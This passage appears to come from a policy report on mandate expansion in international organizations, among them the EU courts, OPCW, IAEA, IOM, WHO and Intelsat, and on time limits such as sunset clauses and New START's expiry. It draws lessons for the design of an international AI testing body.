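The Court of Justice is an EU institution, so critics of competence creep have looked to national judges for a more independent check. The German constitutional court provided one in May 2020, in a case about bond purchases by the European Central Bank (ECB).

The treaties make the EU responsible for monetary policy in the euro countries and leave economic policy mainly to governments. From 2015 the ECB and the national central banks bought more than €2 trillion of public sector bonds to raise inflation, which was too low. The purchases also made government borrowing cheaper and pushed up the price of houses and shares. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that the programme was monetary policy because its aim was price stability, whatever its side effects.

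The German judges, by seven votes to one, called this reasoning "simply not comprehensible" and held that the EU court's judgment went beyond the EU's powers. They argued that a body could claim almost any power if its stated aim were enough to justify its actions, so the ECB had to weigh the economic effects of the purchases against the benefits. They gave the ECB three months to show that it had done so, or the German central bank would have to stop taking part.

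The ECB supplied documents, the German government and parliament declared themselves satisfied within the deadline, and the purchases continued. The ruling had some value because it forced the ECB to account for its decision, but it did not take away any of the bank's powers.

It also set off a dispute about who has the last word. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany and closed them in December 2021 after the government gave assurances. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held that Poland had broken EU law when its constitutional tribunal carried out a similar review (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Monthly Case Law Digest*, 2026). A post on the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025) argues instead that EU law rests on national constitutions, because it came from treaties that each state had to ratify, and several amendments failed when states refused.

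A court that belongs to the higher level may favour that level, while 27 national courts could each exempt their own country from a rule they disliked. For an AI testing body, the risk of such exemptions would be greatest in the few countries that host the leading labs.

### Implied powers at the World Court

International bodies usually have no court of their own where members can challenge them. The nearest thing is the International Court of Justice, which gives advisory opinions at the request of UN organs and agencies but not of individual governments.

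In September 1948 gunmen killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in Jerusalem. The General Assembly asked the World Court whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to its staff. The UN Charter didn't mention this power, but in its *Reparation* opinion of 1949 the Court held that the UN also has powers "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". The Court reasoned that staff on dangerous missions need to know that the UN will protect them, so the UN had to be able to make claims on their behalf.

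Green Hackworth, an American judge, dissented in part, arguing that implied powers should follow from powers the Charter expressly grants and go no further than is necessary to use them. The majority's reading, which starts from the body's duties, allows many more implied powers. The Court went further in 1962, after some members, including France and the Soviet Union, refused to pay for peacekeeping forces that the Charter doesn't mention. It held that when an action is appropriate for one of the UN's stated purposes, the UN is presumed to have the power to take it. A great many actions are appropriate for the first of those purposes, maintaining international peace and security.

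The Court was stricter with the World Health Organization (WHO). In 1993 the WHO's assembly asked whether a state would break its legal obligations by using nuclear weapons in war, given the effects on health and the environment. The WHO's constitution sets a very broad objective, the highest possible level of health for all peoples, and then lists 22 functions. In 1996 the Court voted eleven to three not to answer. It said the listed functions let the WHO deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but those effects are the same whether or not using the weapons is legal. It added that an agency has only the powers its members gave it for its specialty, and that questions about arms and the use of force belonged to the UN itself.

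On the same day, the Court did answer a similar question from the General Assembly, so the limit on the WHO kept the issue away from one international body without returning it to governments. The judges could set that limit more easily because another body was already responsible for the issue. A new AI body might have few others around it with clear tasks of their own, which would make its limits harder to set.

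### Wording that held and wording that stretched

The broadest readings in these cases came from wording about purposes, such as a single market or international peace. Judges reading a purpose ask whether a measure helps to achieve it, and a competent drafter can usually show that it does. One exception came in 1996, when the Court of Justice held that Article 352, despite its breadth, did not let the EU join the European Convention on Human Rights, because joining would be a change of constitutional significance. Governments later put the power into the Lisbon Treaty, so the EU gained it through authorized expansion instead of creep, which is about the best result a written limit can produce.

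Naming a narrow subject limited the WHO's powers but not those of Congress in Wickard v. Filburn, mainly because only the judges in Filburn extended the power to anything that affected the subject. "Commerce" is a specific word, but almost everything affects commerce. AI would have the same problem. If a body may regulate "AI risks to security", and judges include anything that affects security, its mandate will cover most of the economy once companies use AI in most of their work.

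Named exclusions did best, but the judges read the pay exclusion narrowly, and lawmakers could try to get around the exclusions for health and strikes by using another treaty article. If the founders of the AI testing body barred it from ordering a company to withdraw a model, then by the reasoning in the minimum wage case, it could still publish a failing grade that customers treat as a ban. The exclusion would also need to apply to the whole mandate, including any clause on emergencies or on cooperation with other bodies.

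De Búrca would probably put less weight on any of this, treating constitutional texts as a starting point and holding that institutions settle the real division of powers through practice over time. The American record supports that view fairly well, since *Wickard* and *Lopez* reached different results under the same clause.

### Disputes that never reach a court

Judges rule only on cases that somebody brings, so when a clear limit leads officials to drop an idea early, there is no ruling to count. Van den Brink thinks that worries about creeping competences have made EU lawmakers more cautious about proposing laws. The timing of legislation, which van den Brink also describes, is better evidence that limits work. Single-market laws multiplied after governments created what is now Article 114, immigration laws after the Amsterdam Treaty, and criminal laws after the Lisbon Treaty, each time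 because the treaty had made it easier to legislate. If lawmakers could always stretch an existing power, they would not have needed to wait. This suggests that lists of powers restrain lawmakers more than the handful of annulments implies, though easier voting rules explain part of the growth.

A lack of court cases can also hide competence creep. In the 1970s the European Community passed a series of environmental laws although its treaty did not mention the environment. It relied on its power to regulate the common market and on the forerunner of Article 352, both of which required unanimity. No government challenged the Community's power to pass these laws, because every government that could have sued had voted for them.

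## Case histories of international bodies with narrow tasks

Members of most international organizations can't sue over a disputed power, so they fight over it through votes, budgets and refusals to take part. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the IAEA, the International Organization for Migration (IOM) and the satellite organization Intelsat each started with a narrow task. The OPCW's members gave it a new power by majority vote, the IAEA's members accept wider inspections one state at a time, and the IOM's staff sought new work. Intelsat's members eventually privatized it.

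### A majority vote on chemical weapons

The OPCW has implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Its inspectors check what states declare, watch them destroy their stocks, and can investigate reports of an attack. Syria joined in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, and reports of further attacks soon followed. The OPCW's fact-finding team in Syria could confirm that chemical weapons had been used, but it had no authority to identify who had used them.

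In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It gave the team a one-year mandate and extended it for another year in 2016. The team held Syrian government forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It held the Islamic State group responsible for other attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed a further extension in October 2017, and SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, records two more Russian vetoes within 24 hours that November. The team then closed with several important cases still open.

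No member has a veto at the OPCW. In the spring of 2018, 65 states, a third of the membership, asked for a special session, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). Britain and 30 other countries proposed that OPCW staff identify the people behind chemical attacks in Syria. Opponents offered five amendments and lost the vote on each. On 27 June the members adopted the British text by 82 votes to 24.

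McLeish's *Chemical weapons* also reports 26 abstentions. The Convention requires two thirds of the members "present and voting", and the OPCW doesn't count abstainers as voting. So the British text won 77 percent of the votes that counted, but only 62 percent of the states that answered the roll call supported it. Russia counted all 193 members and pointed out that 111 had not voted in favour.

Russia's main objection was legal. *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2018) argues that only an amendment to the Convention could give the OPCW this task, and that blaming a state is part of the Security Council's exclusive power to coerce states. A single negative vote defeats such an amendment, so on Russia's reading Syria could have vetoed an inquiry into its own conduct. That explains why Britain and its allies avoided the amendment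 route, though it doesn't prove that they were entitled to.

Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, makes the legal case against the vote more carefully. Even a properly conducted vote can't authorize something outside an organization's powers, as the World Court said when it declined to answer the WHO's question on nuclear weapons. In Orakhelashvili's view, the OPCW's verification work concerns the weapons a state possesses, whereas blame for an attack concerns what the state did in a war. The Convention also gives the staff a modest supporting role and tells them to refer unresolved doubts about compliance to the member states, but the 2018 vote handed such doubts to the staff. Unlike the Security Council, the staff also can't compel a government to let them in.

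The argument about access was a fair prediction, since the new team had to work without the Syrian government's cooperation until that government fell in December 2024. The argument about possession is weaker, because the Convention bans use as well as possession. Its rules for investigating an alleged attack already require inspectors to report any information that might identify the origin of the weapons, and the members borrowed almost exactly that wording in the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018). The Convention also lets them delegate functions to the staff. The vote stretched the treaty but probably did not exceed it.

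Opponents next tried to block the funding. In October 2018 the OPCW's budget, which included money for the new task, got 27 votes in the 41-member Executive Council, one short of the 28 it needed. The full membership then passed the budget by 99 to 27 and voted down a Chinese and Russian proposal for a working group to review how the staff would carry out the June decision.

In 2020 the new team blamed Syrian government forces for attacks in March 2017, the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons (*Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, The Trench). By January 2026 the team had issued five reports on seven attacks (*Assad's chemical legacy*, Defence24). In the most recent, it blamed the Syrian air force for dropping chlorine on the town of Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 named people (*OPCW implicates Syrian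 air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks*, The Brussels Times).

Whether this was competence creep depends on how one interprets the Security Council veto. If the Council, by failing to renew the joint team, decided that no international body should name the attackers, then a majority went around that decision and imposed on Russia and Syria a power they had refused. If one state was simply shielding its ally, the majority restored a function that the Council had created and twice approved. Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's head, took the second view and called the missing attribution a "major gap" (Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). Meier (2018), in *Chemical Weapons Attacks*, likewise expected the wider mandate to strengthen control of the weapons. Members voted openly on whether the OPCW should have the power, so the expansion was authorized, though by a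 disputed procedure.

The staff's later use of the power is better evidence about creep. In the same 2018 decision, the members endorsed "universal attribution", the idea that somebody should identify the perpetrators of every chemical attack anywhere. An ambitious secretariat could have treated this as permission to investigate worldwide. Instead, in November 2025 Director-General Fernando Arias told the members that the power covered only Syria, and that they would have to decide about any other country case by case. Outside Syria, the staff can help with a national investigation if the state asks.

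The war in Ukraine has tested this limit. In November 2026 Ukraine published a national report concluding that Russia was using riot control agents on the battlefield, which the Convention forbids. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain said that the OPCW's staff had confirmed the report's methodology, and called on members to support an independent OPCW identification of those responsible. Eight years after the vote on Syria, Britain was still asking for a separate decision. The staff had not expanded their narrow powers themselves, even though some of the OPCW's most influential members wanted them to have more.

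It would be hard to take away the OPCW's power to identify chemical attackers in Syria. Russia still said in October 2025 that identifying attackers went beyond the Convention, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025). To reverse the 2018 decision, Russia would need two thirds of the votes. In November 2026 it got only 46 votes when it ran for a seat on the Executive Council, its fourth defeat in a row, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*.

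### Consent, state by state, to nuclear inspection

The IAEA opened in 1957 to promote civil nuclear energy and to check that countries do not divert it to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections covering all their nuclear material. In practice, inspectors mostly checked material that states had declared, at places agreed in advance. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors had been visiting for years.

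The IAEA had the formal power to demand a special inspection at an undeclared location. When it demanded one in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An organization's founding documents may therefore give it much more power than it can use.

The IAEA's staff sorted their ideas for better inspections into those that the existing agreements allowed and those that needed new legal authority. They started applying the first group in the mid-1990s. For the second group, the members negotiated a model text, the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must report much more, including its uranium mines and its manufacture of enrichment equipment, and let inspectors into more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Countries with large nuclear industries, such as Germany and Japan,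 worried about the cost and about trade secrets.

Each state decides for itself whether to accept the protocol, so no majority can impose it. It is in force in about 140 states. Brazil and Egypt have long stayed out, and Egypt objects to taking on more obligations while Israel remains outside the treaty. Iran signed in 2003 and applied the protocol without ratifying it. It stopped in 2006, started again in 2016 under its nuclear deal with six powers, and stopped again in 2021.

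Iran's record shows how reversible this arrangement can be. Iran stopped the wider inspections without needing anyone's permission, even though it was the country where other members most wanted them. An AI testing body that relied on separate consent would have the same weakness with whichever government hosted the most worrying lab.

Consent can also become less voluntary over time. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology, made the IAEA's Additional Protocol a normal condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, with an exception that suits Argentina and Brazil. The exporters made the protocol harder to refuse without changing the IAEA's mandate.

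The IAEA's closest case of competence creep came later and involved no new legal power. Staff had begun to plan inspections around everything they knew about a country, including information from outside sources, instead of applying a standard list of checks to each facility. In 2012 Russia and several other members complained that they had never approved this "state-level concept" and that it gave staff too much room for political judgment. The Director General responded with reports in 2013 and 2014, in which he promised that inspectors would stay within each state's safeguards agreement. The complaints became quieter, and the staff kept the method.

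### Staff, donors and migration

Governments founded the predecessor of the International Organization for Migration (IOM) in 1951 to move refugees and migrants out of post-war Europe. A new constitution, in force since 1989, let it serve refugees, displaced people and "other individuals in need of international migration services", which could mean almost any migrant. *How IOM Reshaped Its Obligations on Climate-Related Migration* (Hall 2023) reports that over 90 percent of the IOM's money comes from donors who pay for particular projects, and that 97 percent of its staff work in the field.

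Until the late 1980s, the emergency work of the International Organization for Migration (IOM) was mostly transport and medical checks for people resettling in another country. That changed after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and large numbers of foreign workers had to leave. Because they were not fleeing their own countries, they were not legally refugees, and the UN refugee agency had no clear claim to the job. It offered to lead the response anyway, without success. *Crisis and Change at IOM* (Kreuder-Sonnen and Tantow) attributes the IOM's role largely to the United States, which dominated the IOM, led the military coalition and thought the refugee agency too liberal. An IOM team flew into Kuwait City on the US ambassador's plane because the airport was closed to normal traffic. The IOM evacuated about 155,000 people by the end of 1990 and later helped more than 600,000 displaced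 Kurds return home.

The operation was supposed to be a one-off. But in 1992 the IOM's head set up a permanent emergency unit. It did not need the members' approval because it at first used existing staff and money. In 1995 the staff proposed to write emergency help into the IOM's strategic plan. Some members worried about duplicating other organizations' work, but none seriously opposed the proposal.

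Kreuder-Sonnen and Tantow find a similar sequence in later crises. The IOM sees a job that nobody is doing, does it quickly with the backing of a powerful member, and then creates a programme that makes it routine. During the Libyan civil war in 2011, 46 governments asked the IOM to evacuate their citizens. Within two years, its council had created a permanent emergency fund and approved a general framework for migration crises.

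During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, the pressure to expand the work of the International Organization for Migration (IOM) came more from a member state than from its staff. The IOM hesitated to get involved because it feared for its employees, but the US government insisted. The IOM ended up running Ebola treatment units and training academies, although the epidemic had little to do with migration. The Netherlands and some other members questioned whether its mandate allowed this. The IOM's leaders replied that migration was a "cross-cutting issue", American support quieted the critics, and the IOM created a new framework for health work at borders. Much of this account comes from interviews with IOM officials, who probably remember their organization as quicker and more useful than its rivals would, but the new units and frameworks are documented.

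The IOM's climate work began without an emergency operation or a powerful sponsor. In 2006 the staff asked members to pay for a small expert meeting on environmental migration. The members did not, and one IOM official recalled developed countries saying the subject was outside the mandate. The UN Population Fund paid instead. The staff then published research, put the subject on the council's agenda and found one government, Greece, willing to finance a conference.

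At the IOM council meeting of November 2008, members complained about a form of "mandate creep" and urged the staff to stick to twelve agreed activities. The Director General replied that there should be no mandate creep, but also listed climate change among the emerging fields the IOM would work in. The official record shows no objection. By 2009 some members were describing climate displacement as especially important, and in 2011 it was the theme of the IOM's main policy forum. Hall concludes that the IOM thereby acquired a formal mandate, but "tacit consent" seems more accurate because Hall's account includes no vote to add the task.

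The staff also compiled 300 pages of existing projects, including soil conservation and reforestation in Haiti, as proof of the IOM's experience in the field. One member government had visited the Haitian project but would not pay for that work. It told Hall that mission creep was occurring but wasn't dangerous, because "someone needs to do it".

This is the clearest creep in the four histories, and donor control did little to prevent it. Each donor decides what its own money buys, so it has little reason to argue about the mandate in the council. A government that disapproves of a project can withhold its own money but can't stop other donors from funding it. Project funding therefore gives donors tight control over each project but only loose control over the organization as a whole. Hall suggests that members who want a more focused agency should earmark less, or at least tie earmarked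 money to the agency's core work. Founders of an AI testing body could act on this by funding the body from regular dues and restricting outside grants.

*Moving beyond Mandates* (2024) argues that international bodies do not always seek to grow, contrary to a common assumption. Individual leaders weigh the money and the fit with existing work, it argues, and sometimes decide against expansion. One body it follows, the UN Development Programme, started in 1965 with no environmental task. William Draper, its head from 1986 to 1993, saw the environment as future business, and a new international fund supplied the money, including more than $150 million between 1994 and 1997.

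### Powers that organizations take in an emergency

The IOM mostly offered services to governments that wanted them, but organizations sometimes use a crisis to act against a member's wishes. Kreuder-Sonnen's 2019 book *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* compares emergency powers that became normal with others that were rolled back, including one of each from the WHO.

During the 2003 SARS outbreak, the WHO advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong, Guangdong province and later Toronto. Its Director-General also publicly criticized China for withholding information. The WHO's rules gave it no authority to issue such warnings without the consent of the governments concerned. In 2005 its members adopted new rules that authorized most of what the WHO had done. The Director-General could now declare an international health emergency, make recommendations to all states, and act on reports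 from unofficial sources.

In June 2009 the WHO declared a swine flu pandemic, which triggered vaccine contracts in several countries. The virus turned out milder than many had feared, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger and being secretive about its advisers, some of whom had links to drug companies. The WHO commissioned an outside review, began to publish the names of its emergency advisers, and loosened the link between its pandemic alerts and what governments were expected to do. It kept the legal power to declare an emergency but seems to have become reluctant to use it. Health officials identified Ebola in West Africa in March 2014, but the WHO didn't declare an emergency until August.

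Kreuder-Sonnen argues that an international organization tends to keep an emergency power if it can persuade people that its measures were proportionate, meaning that they suited the threat, went no further than necessary and were worth the intrusion. If critics win that public argument, members tend to roll the power back. The WHO won the argument over its response to SARS but lost the one over swine flu.

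Critics of the Security Council's blacklist of terrorism suspects won better procedures, but the Council kept the list. After the attacks of September 2001, the Council required all states to freeze the assets of people it linked to al-Qaeda, with no hearing and no end date. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the list, sued in the EU's courts, and in 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation that applied the freeze to him. The Council appointed an ombudsperson in 2009 to examine requests for removal, and in 2011 it made the ombudsperson's recommendations much harder to override.

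It is hard to tell whether an international body acted on good arguments or was lucky. SARS killed almost a tenth of the people known to have caught it and was gone within months, so the WHO's boldness looked wise. If swine flu had been as deadly, the same declaration and the same secrecy might have caused the WHO little trouble. An AI body that ordered a company to take a model offline would be even harder to judge, because if the order worked, there would be no disaster to show that it had been needed. Members might take away a useful power, or keep a useless one after a disaster that the order had done nothing to stop.

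Kreuder-Sonnen and Tantow expect the largest jumps in an organization's role when enterprising staff have the support of the strongest states. The IOM had that support in the Gulf and during the Ebola outbreak. Few had reason to oppose its new roles, because it was rescuing people and treating the sick at governments' request.

### Satellites and the way out

In August 1964, eleven countries signed interim agreements to build a single worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States had the rockets and most of the technology, so an American company, Comsat, held about 61 percent of the shares and managed the system. European governments disliked this but accepted it because the terms were provisional. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973 after hard negotiations, gave other members more say and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff over several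 years.

The permanent agreements also protected Intelsat from competitors. Members had to consult Intelsat before using a separate international satellite system, to avoid causing Intelsat significant economic harm. The United States, which had done most to create the organization, opened the way for rivals in 1984, when President Reagan declared competing systems to be in the national interest. The American company PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988, the year the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened.

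By the 1990s, competitors objected to Intelsat's tax and legal privileges, and its managers complained that more than a hundred governments took too long to make decisions. In 2000 the US Congress passed a law threatening to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it privatized. Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company in July 2001. Poorer countries feared that the company would drop unprofitable routes, so the members kept a small intergovernmental organization to monitor whether it kept its promise to continue serving those countries. The company later went through bankruptcy, and the Luxembourg satellite operator SES bought it in 2025.

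Governments can wind up a large and successful international operation, as they did with Intelsat, but the conditions there were favourable. Customers had other ways to make a call, and the largest member wanted the change and controlled a market that Intelsat couldn't do without. The telecommunications companies that had invested in Intelsat might have defended it, as Pierson's theory predicts, but they became shareholders in the new firm. Intelsat's work went to a market instead of returning to national governments. Testing AI models could also move to a market if private auditors became good enough, although a government that wanted the testing power for itself would gain little from that.

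### Whether the growth met a need

These four histories show whether staff or governments acted first, which the counts across organizations mostly can't. The IOM's staff worked on climate for years before its council became receptive to the subject, and the WHO issued its SARS warnings two years before its members made such warnings lawful. At the OPCW, governments acted first and the staff followed. Four cases are too few to show how often international bodies grow by any of these routes.

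The order of events doesn't show whether the new work was necessary, but at the OPCW it seems to have been. After the joint team lapsed, nobody at the UN or the OPCW had the job of publicly naming the attackers in newly confirmed cases, and Russia vetoed several attempts in the Security Council to restart such investigations. A separate UN body was collecting evidence on crimes in Syria, but for use in later prosecutions. The suspicion that Syria had hidden part of its programme also proved correct. Defence24 reports that in May 2026, with the new Syrian government's help, OPCW experts found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

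The IAEA's need was equally plain, since its inspectors had missed a weapons programme at a site they knew well. The IOM's need is less clear. Somebody had to evacuate the workers from Kuwait, but the refugee agency had volunteered, so the emergency did not show that the IOM had to do it. Reforesting Haiti may also have been worthwhile, but it is hard to see why a migration agency was the right body for it.

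Intelsat met a need at first, since in 1964 a single system shared by governments was probably the quickest way to link the continents by satellite. By the late 1990s private companies could provide those links.

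## What happens when time limits come due

An end date lets governments transfer a power without deciding whether the transfer should be permanent, as Intelsat's members did with their interim agreements. How much protection an end date gives depends on what happens if nobody acts before that date. There are five common designs.

- With a fixed end, the arrangement stops on the date, and members who want to keep it have to negotiate a new one.
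- With a sunset clause, the arrangement stops unless members vote to renew it.
- With automatic renewal, it runs for another term unless members object. Many EU laws that let the Commission fill in technical details work like this. The power lasts five years, then extends itself unless the European Parliament or the Council opposes the extension.
- With a review clause, members have to evaluate the arrangement by the date, but it continues whatever they find.
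- With a scheduled phase-out, it shrinks in steps that members agree in advance, until nothing is left.

### How common time limits are

Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, examined a random sample of agreements from the UN's treaty register and found that most have an end date, including just over half of the environmental agreements and over 80 percent of the economic ones.

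Koremenos's explanation is uncertainty. When a shock could change who gains from an agreement, governments don't want to commit to it forever. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) had already found that they choose finite terms more often as uncertainty rises.

The main example in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set each producing country's export quota to raise and stabilize prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. A limited term let both groups sign. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent over that period. Cooperation on coffee therefore lasted much longer than any one agreement. Koremenos counts the cartel's eventual end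 as a success because the problems behind it had been solved. Coffee growers may have disagreed, since prices roughly halved within months of the quotas' collapse in 1989.

End dates may also make it easier to reach a deal. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. Some of the gap might be because governments use end dates for easier subjects, but it makes sense that they argue longer over terms they can't revisit. Founders of an AI body who were in a hurry would have a reason to accept a time limit even if they wanted the body to be permanent.

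But most of these treaties don't create an organization, and governments seem to put end dates on organizations much less often, judging by the handful of expiries in Debre and Dijkstra's count.

End dates are rare inside the UN too. Of the nearly 4,000 mandates (resolutions and other documents) that UN departments cited to justify their latest budgets, about 86 percent have no instructions on review or termination, according to Global Observatory's *The Mandate Trap*. Peacekeeping missions do have clear review procedures. But even where instructions are clear, the United Nations found some "inertia", meaning that governments tend to renew a mandate by default. Since 2010, more than half of the General Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects have been over 80 percent identical to the previous version.

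A mandate with no end date can still end. In casquebleu's *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review*, Eugene Chen argues that newer resolutions routinely replace older ones, and notes that most existing mandates date from the past ten years. The UN's figures on its committees and other intergovernmental forums partly support this. Over about a decade, governments closed more than 50 of them and created more than 60, so the total rose by eight, to more than 240. But the UN usually keeps responsibility for a subject when one mandate replaces another, so Chen's point is better evidence that old mandates don't pile up than that governments can take a subject back from the UN.

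Governments went ahead with another review of UN mandates, although Chen expected it to fail like the previous one, which they abandoned in 2008. In *Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review for an Efficient and Effective United Nations*, a General Assembly resolution of 31 March 2026, they agreed to put a review clause in every new or renewed mandate and to consider a review every three to five years. The UN's 2025 report had proposed expiry clauses for new resolutions, but governments promised these only "as appropriate". They also reaffirmed that a mandate stays valid until it is complete, reaches its own end date or is voted down, so mandates still continue by default.

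Governments also agreed to review the Assembly's existing mandates, but exempted those that create institutions unless members decide otherwise. If the Assembly set up an AI testing body, its founding mandate would probably be exempt. The resolution passed by 168 votes to 4, with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Russia against (United Nations, 2026). *UN80*, from the International Service for Human Rights, reports that a working group has until April 2027 to finish the follow-up, so it is too early to tell whether any mandates will end as a result.

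Twelve civil society groups had lobbied against standard end dates for human rights mandates. They argued in ISHR's *Joint NGO Submission* that an investigation should last as long as the violations and their causes do. Because a government under investigation has an interest in the mandate lapsing, they said, renewal shouldn't depend on consensus, and the government's refusal to cooperate shouldn't count as the investigators' failure. The groups accepted periodic renewal, but at longer intervals.

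This is a good objection, and the joint UN-OPCW team in Syria, which lapsed after Russia's vetoes, illustrates what the groups feared. The objection applies less to the many UN mandates for a report or a meeting, because few governments care enough to fight their renewal. An AI testing body would be closer to a human rights investigation, because it might publish results that embarrass a powerful member's companies.

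### Renewed into permanence

The EU set up its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in 2004 with a five-year term. Britain argued in court that the EU's single-market power did not allow it to create such an agency, and lost in 2006. Before that term ended, the Commission proposed merging ENISA into a new telecoms regulator. The European Parliament and national governments rejected that plan and extended ENISA to 2012, then to 2013, then to 2020. In 2019 they made it permanent and gave it a central role in preparing EU-wide security certificates for digital products. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a wider role, including early warnings of threats and help for companies hit by ransomware.

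Legislators voted on every extension of ENISA's mandate, so its growth was authorized. Cyberattacks also became a much bigger problem over those years, which is a decent reason to renew the mandate. The sunset clause made the EU reconsider the agency, but the main alternative it considered was moving the work to another EU body, which would have kept it at the EU level.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, had an even shorter first assignment. The G7 governments created it in July 1989 and wanted a report by the following April. Members then renewed it for terms of up to eight years. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks and in the middle of a term, they added terrorist financing to its work. They later added the financing of weapons of mass destruction. In 2019 ministers gave the FATF an open-ended mandate.

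The FATF can't fine anybody, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become wary of doing business there. Most of the countries it has listed are not members, so the governments with the strongest reason to let it lapse had no say when its term came up. This probably explains why renewal was so easy.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up its end date after more resistance. In the 1960s, Italy, West Germany and some other states did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever. The treaty was therefore given an initial term of 25 years from 1970, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for further fixed terms.

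In 1995 some non-nuclear states wanted to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for fixed terms, so that they could keep pressing the nuclear powers to disarm. They accepted an indefinite extension in return for promises, including stronger five-yearly reviews and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Members later scheduled a conference on that zone for 2012, but it did not take place. Unhappy governments could complain at the five-yearly reviews, several of which ended without an agreed text, but they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire. Making the treaty permanent was probably still right, since most nuclear inspections depend on it, but it took leverage away from the members with the least power.

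### Ended on schedule

The European Coal and Steel Community's treaty came into force in July 1952 for a fixed term of 50 years, and it expired on time in July 2002.

When the treaty expired, coal and steel came under the EU's general rules on competition, subsidies and trade rather than returning to national control. The Commission had already absorbed the Community's executive in 1967, and governments put the Community's remaining assets into an EU fund for coal and steel research. Some strong powers ended, including the powers to tax producers and to set production quotas, which the Commission had imposed on steel in the 1980s. An AI body with an end date could likewise lose some powers while its work stayed at the higher level, if a larger organization with overlapping powers stood ready to take over.

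Textile quotas are a better example of a temporary measure that ended. In 1961, importing countries persuaded exporters of cotton textiles to accept limits for one year, as an exception to normal trade rules. Governments replaced these limits with a longer arrangement in 1962 and a broader one, the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, in 1974. They renewed the Multi-Fibre Arrangement until 1994, 33 years after the original exception began.

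The agreement that followed in 1995 required importing countries to bring textiles back under normal trade rules in four steps, and it ruled out any extension. Measured by 1990 import volumes, the steps covered 16 percent of their textile imports at the start, 17 percent in 1998, 18 percent in 2002 and the remaining 49 percent on 1 January 2005.

Importing countries chose which products to free first, and mostly picked those with few quotas. Most of the real restrictions therefore survived until the last day, when they ended. Chinese exports surged, and the EU and the United States negotiated new limits with China under a special clause in its terms of entry to the World Trade Organization. The EU's limits expired at the end of 2007 and the American ones at the end of 2008.

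The 1995 deadline held where earlier ones had not. The most likely reason is that exporters had accepted new rules on services and intellectual property in return, as part of the same package of agreements, and importers could not extend the quotas without their consent. A time limit is much more reliable when those who want the arrangement to end can block its extension.

### The end of New START

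New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, and the two governments verified compliance themselves through inspections, data exchanges and a joint commission. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year.

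The treaty ran for ten years from 2011, with an option to extend it by five. According to *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used the option in 2021, two weeks after Biden became president. That left no option to extend it again, so a time limit that had worked like a sunset clause became a fixed end date.

Inspections under New START ended before the treaty did. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* describes how the United States and Russia stopped them during the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, while promising to respect the limits. The US State Department found no large violation, but it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024,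 and it could not confirm compliance without inspections. One member can therefore end the useful part of a treaty long before its expiry date.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits informally for another year, without verification. Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). American officials objected that the treaty did not cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States, or China, whose stockpile had nearly tripled since 2020.

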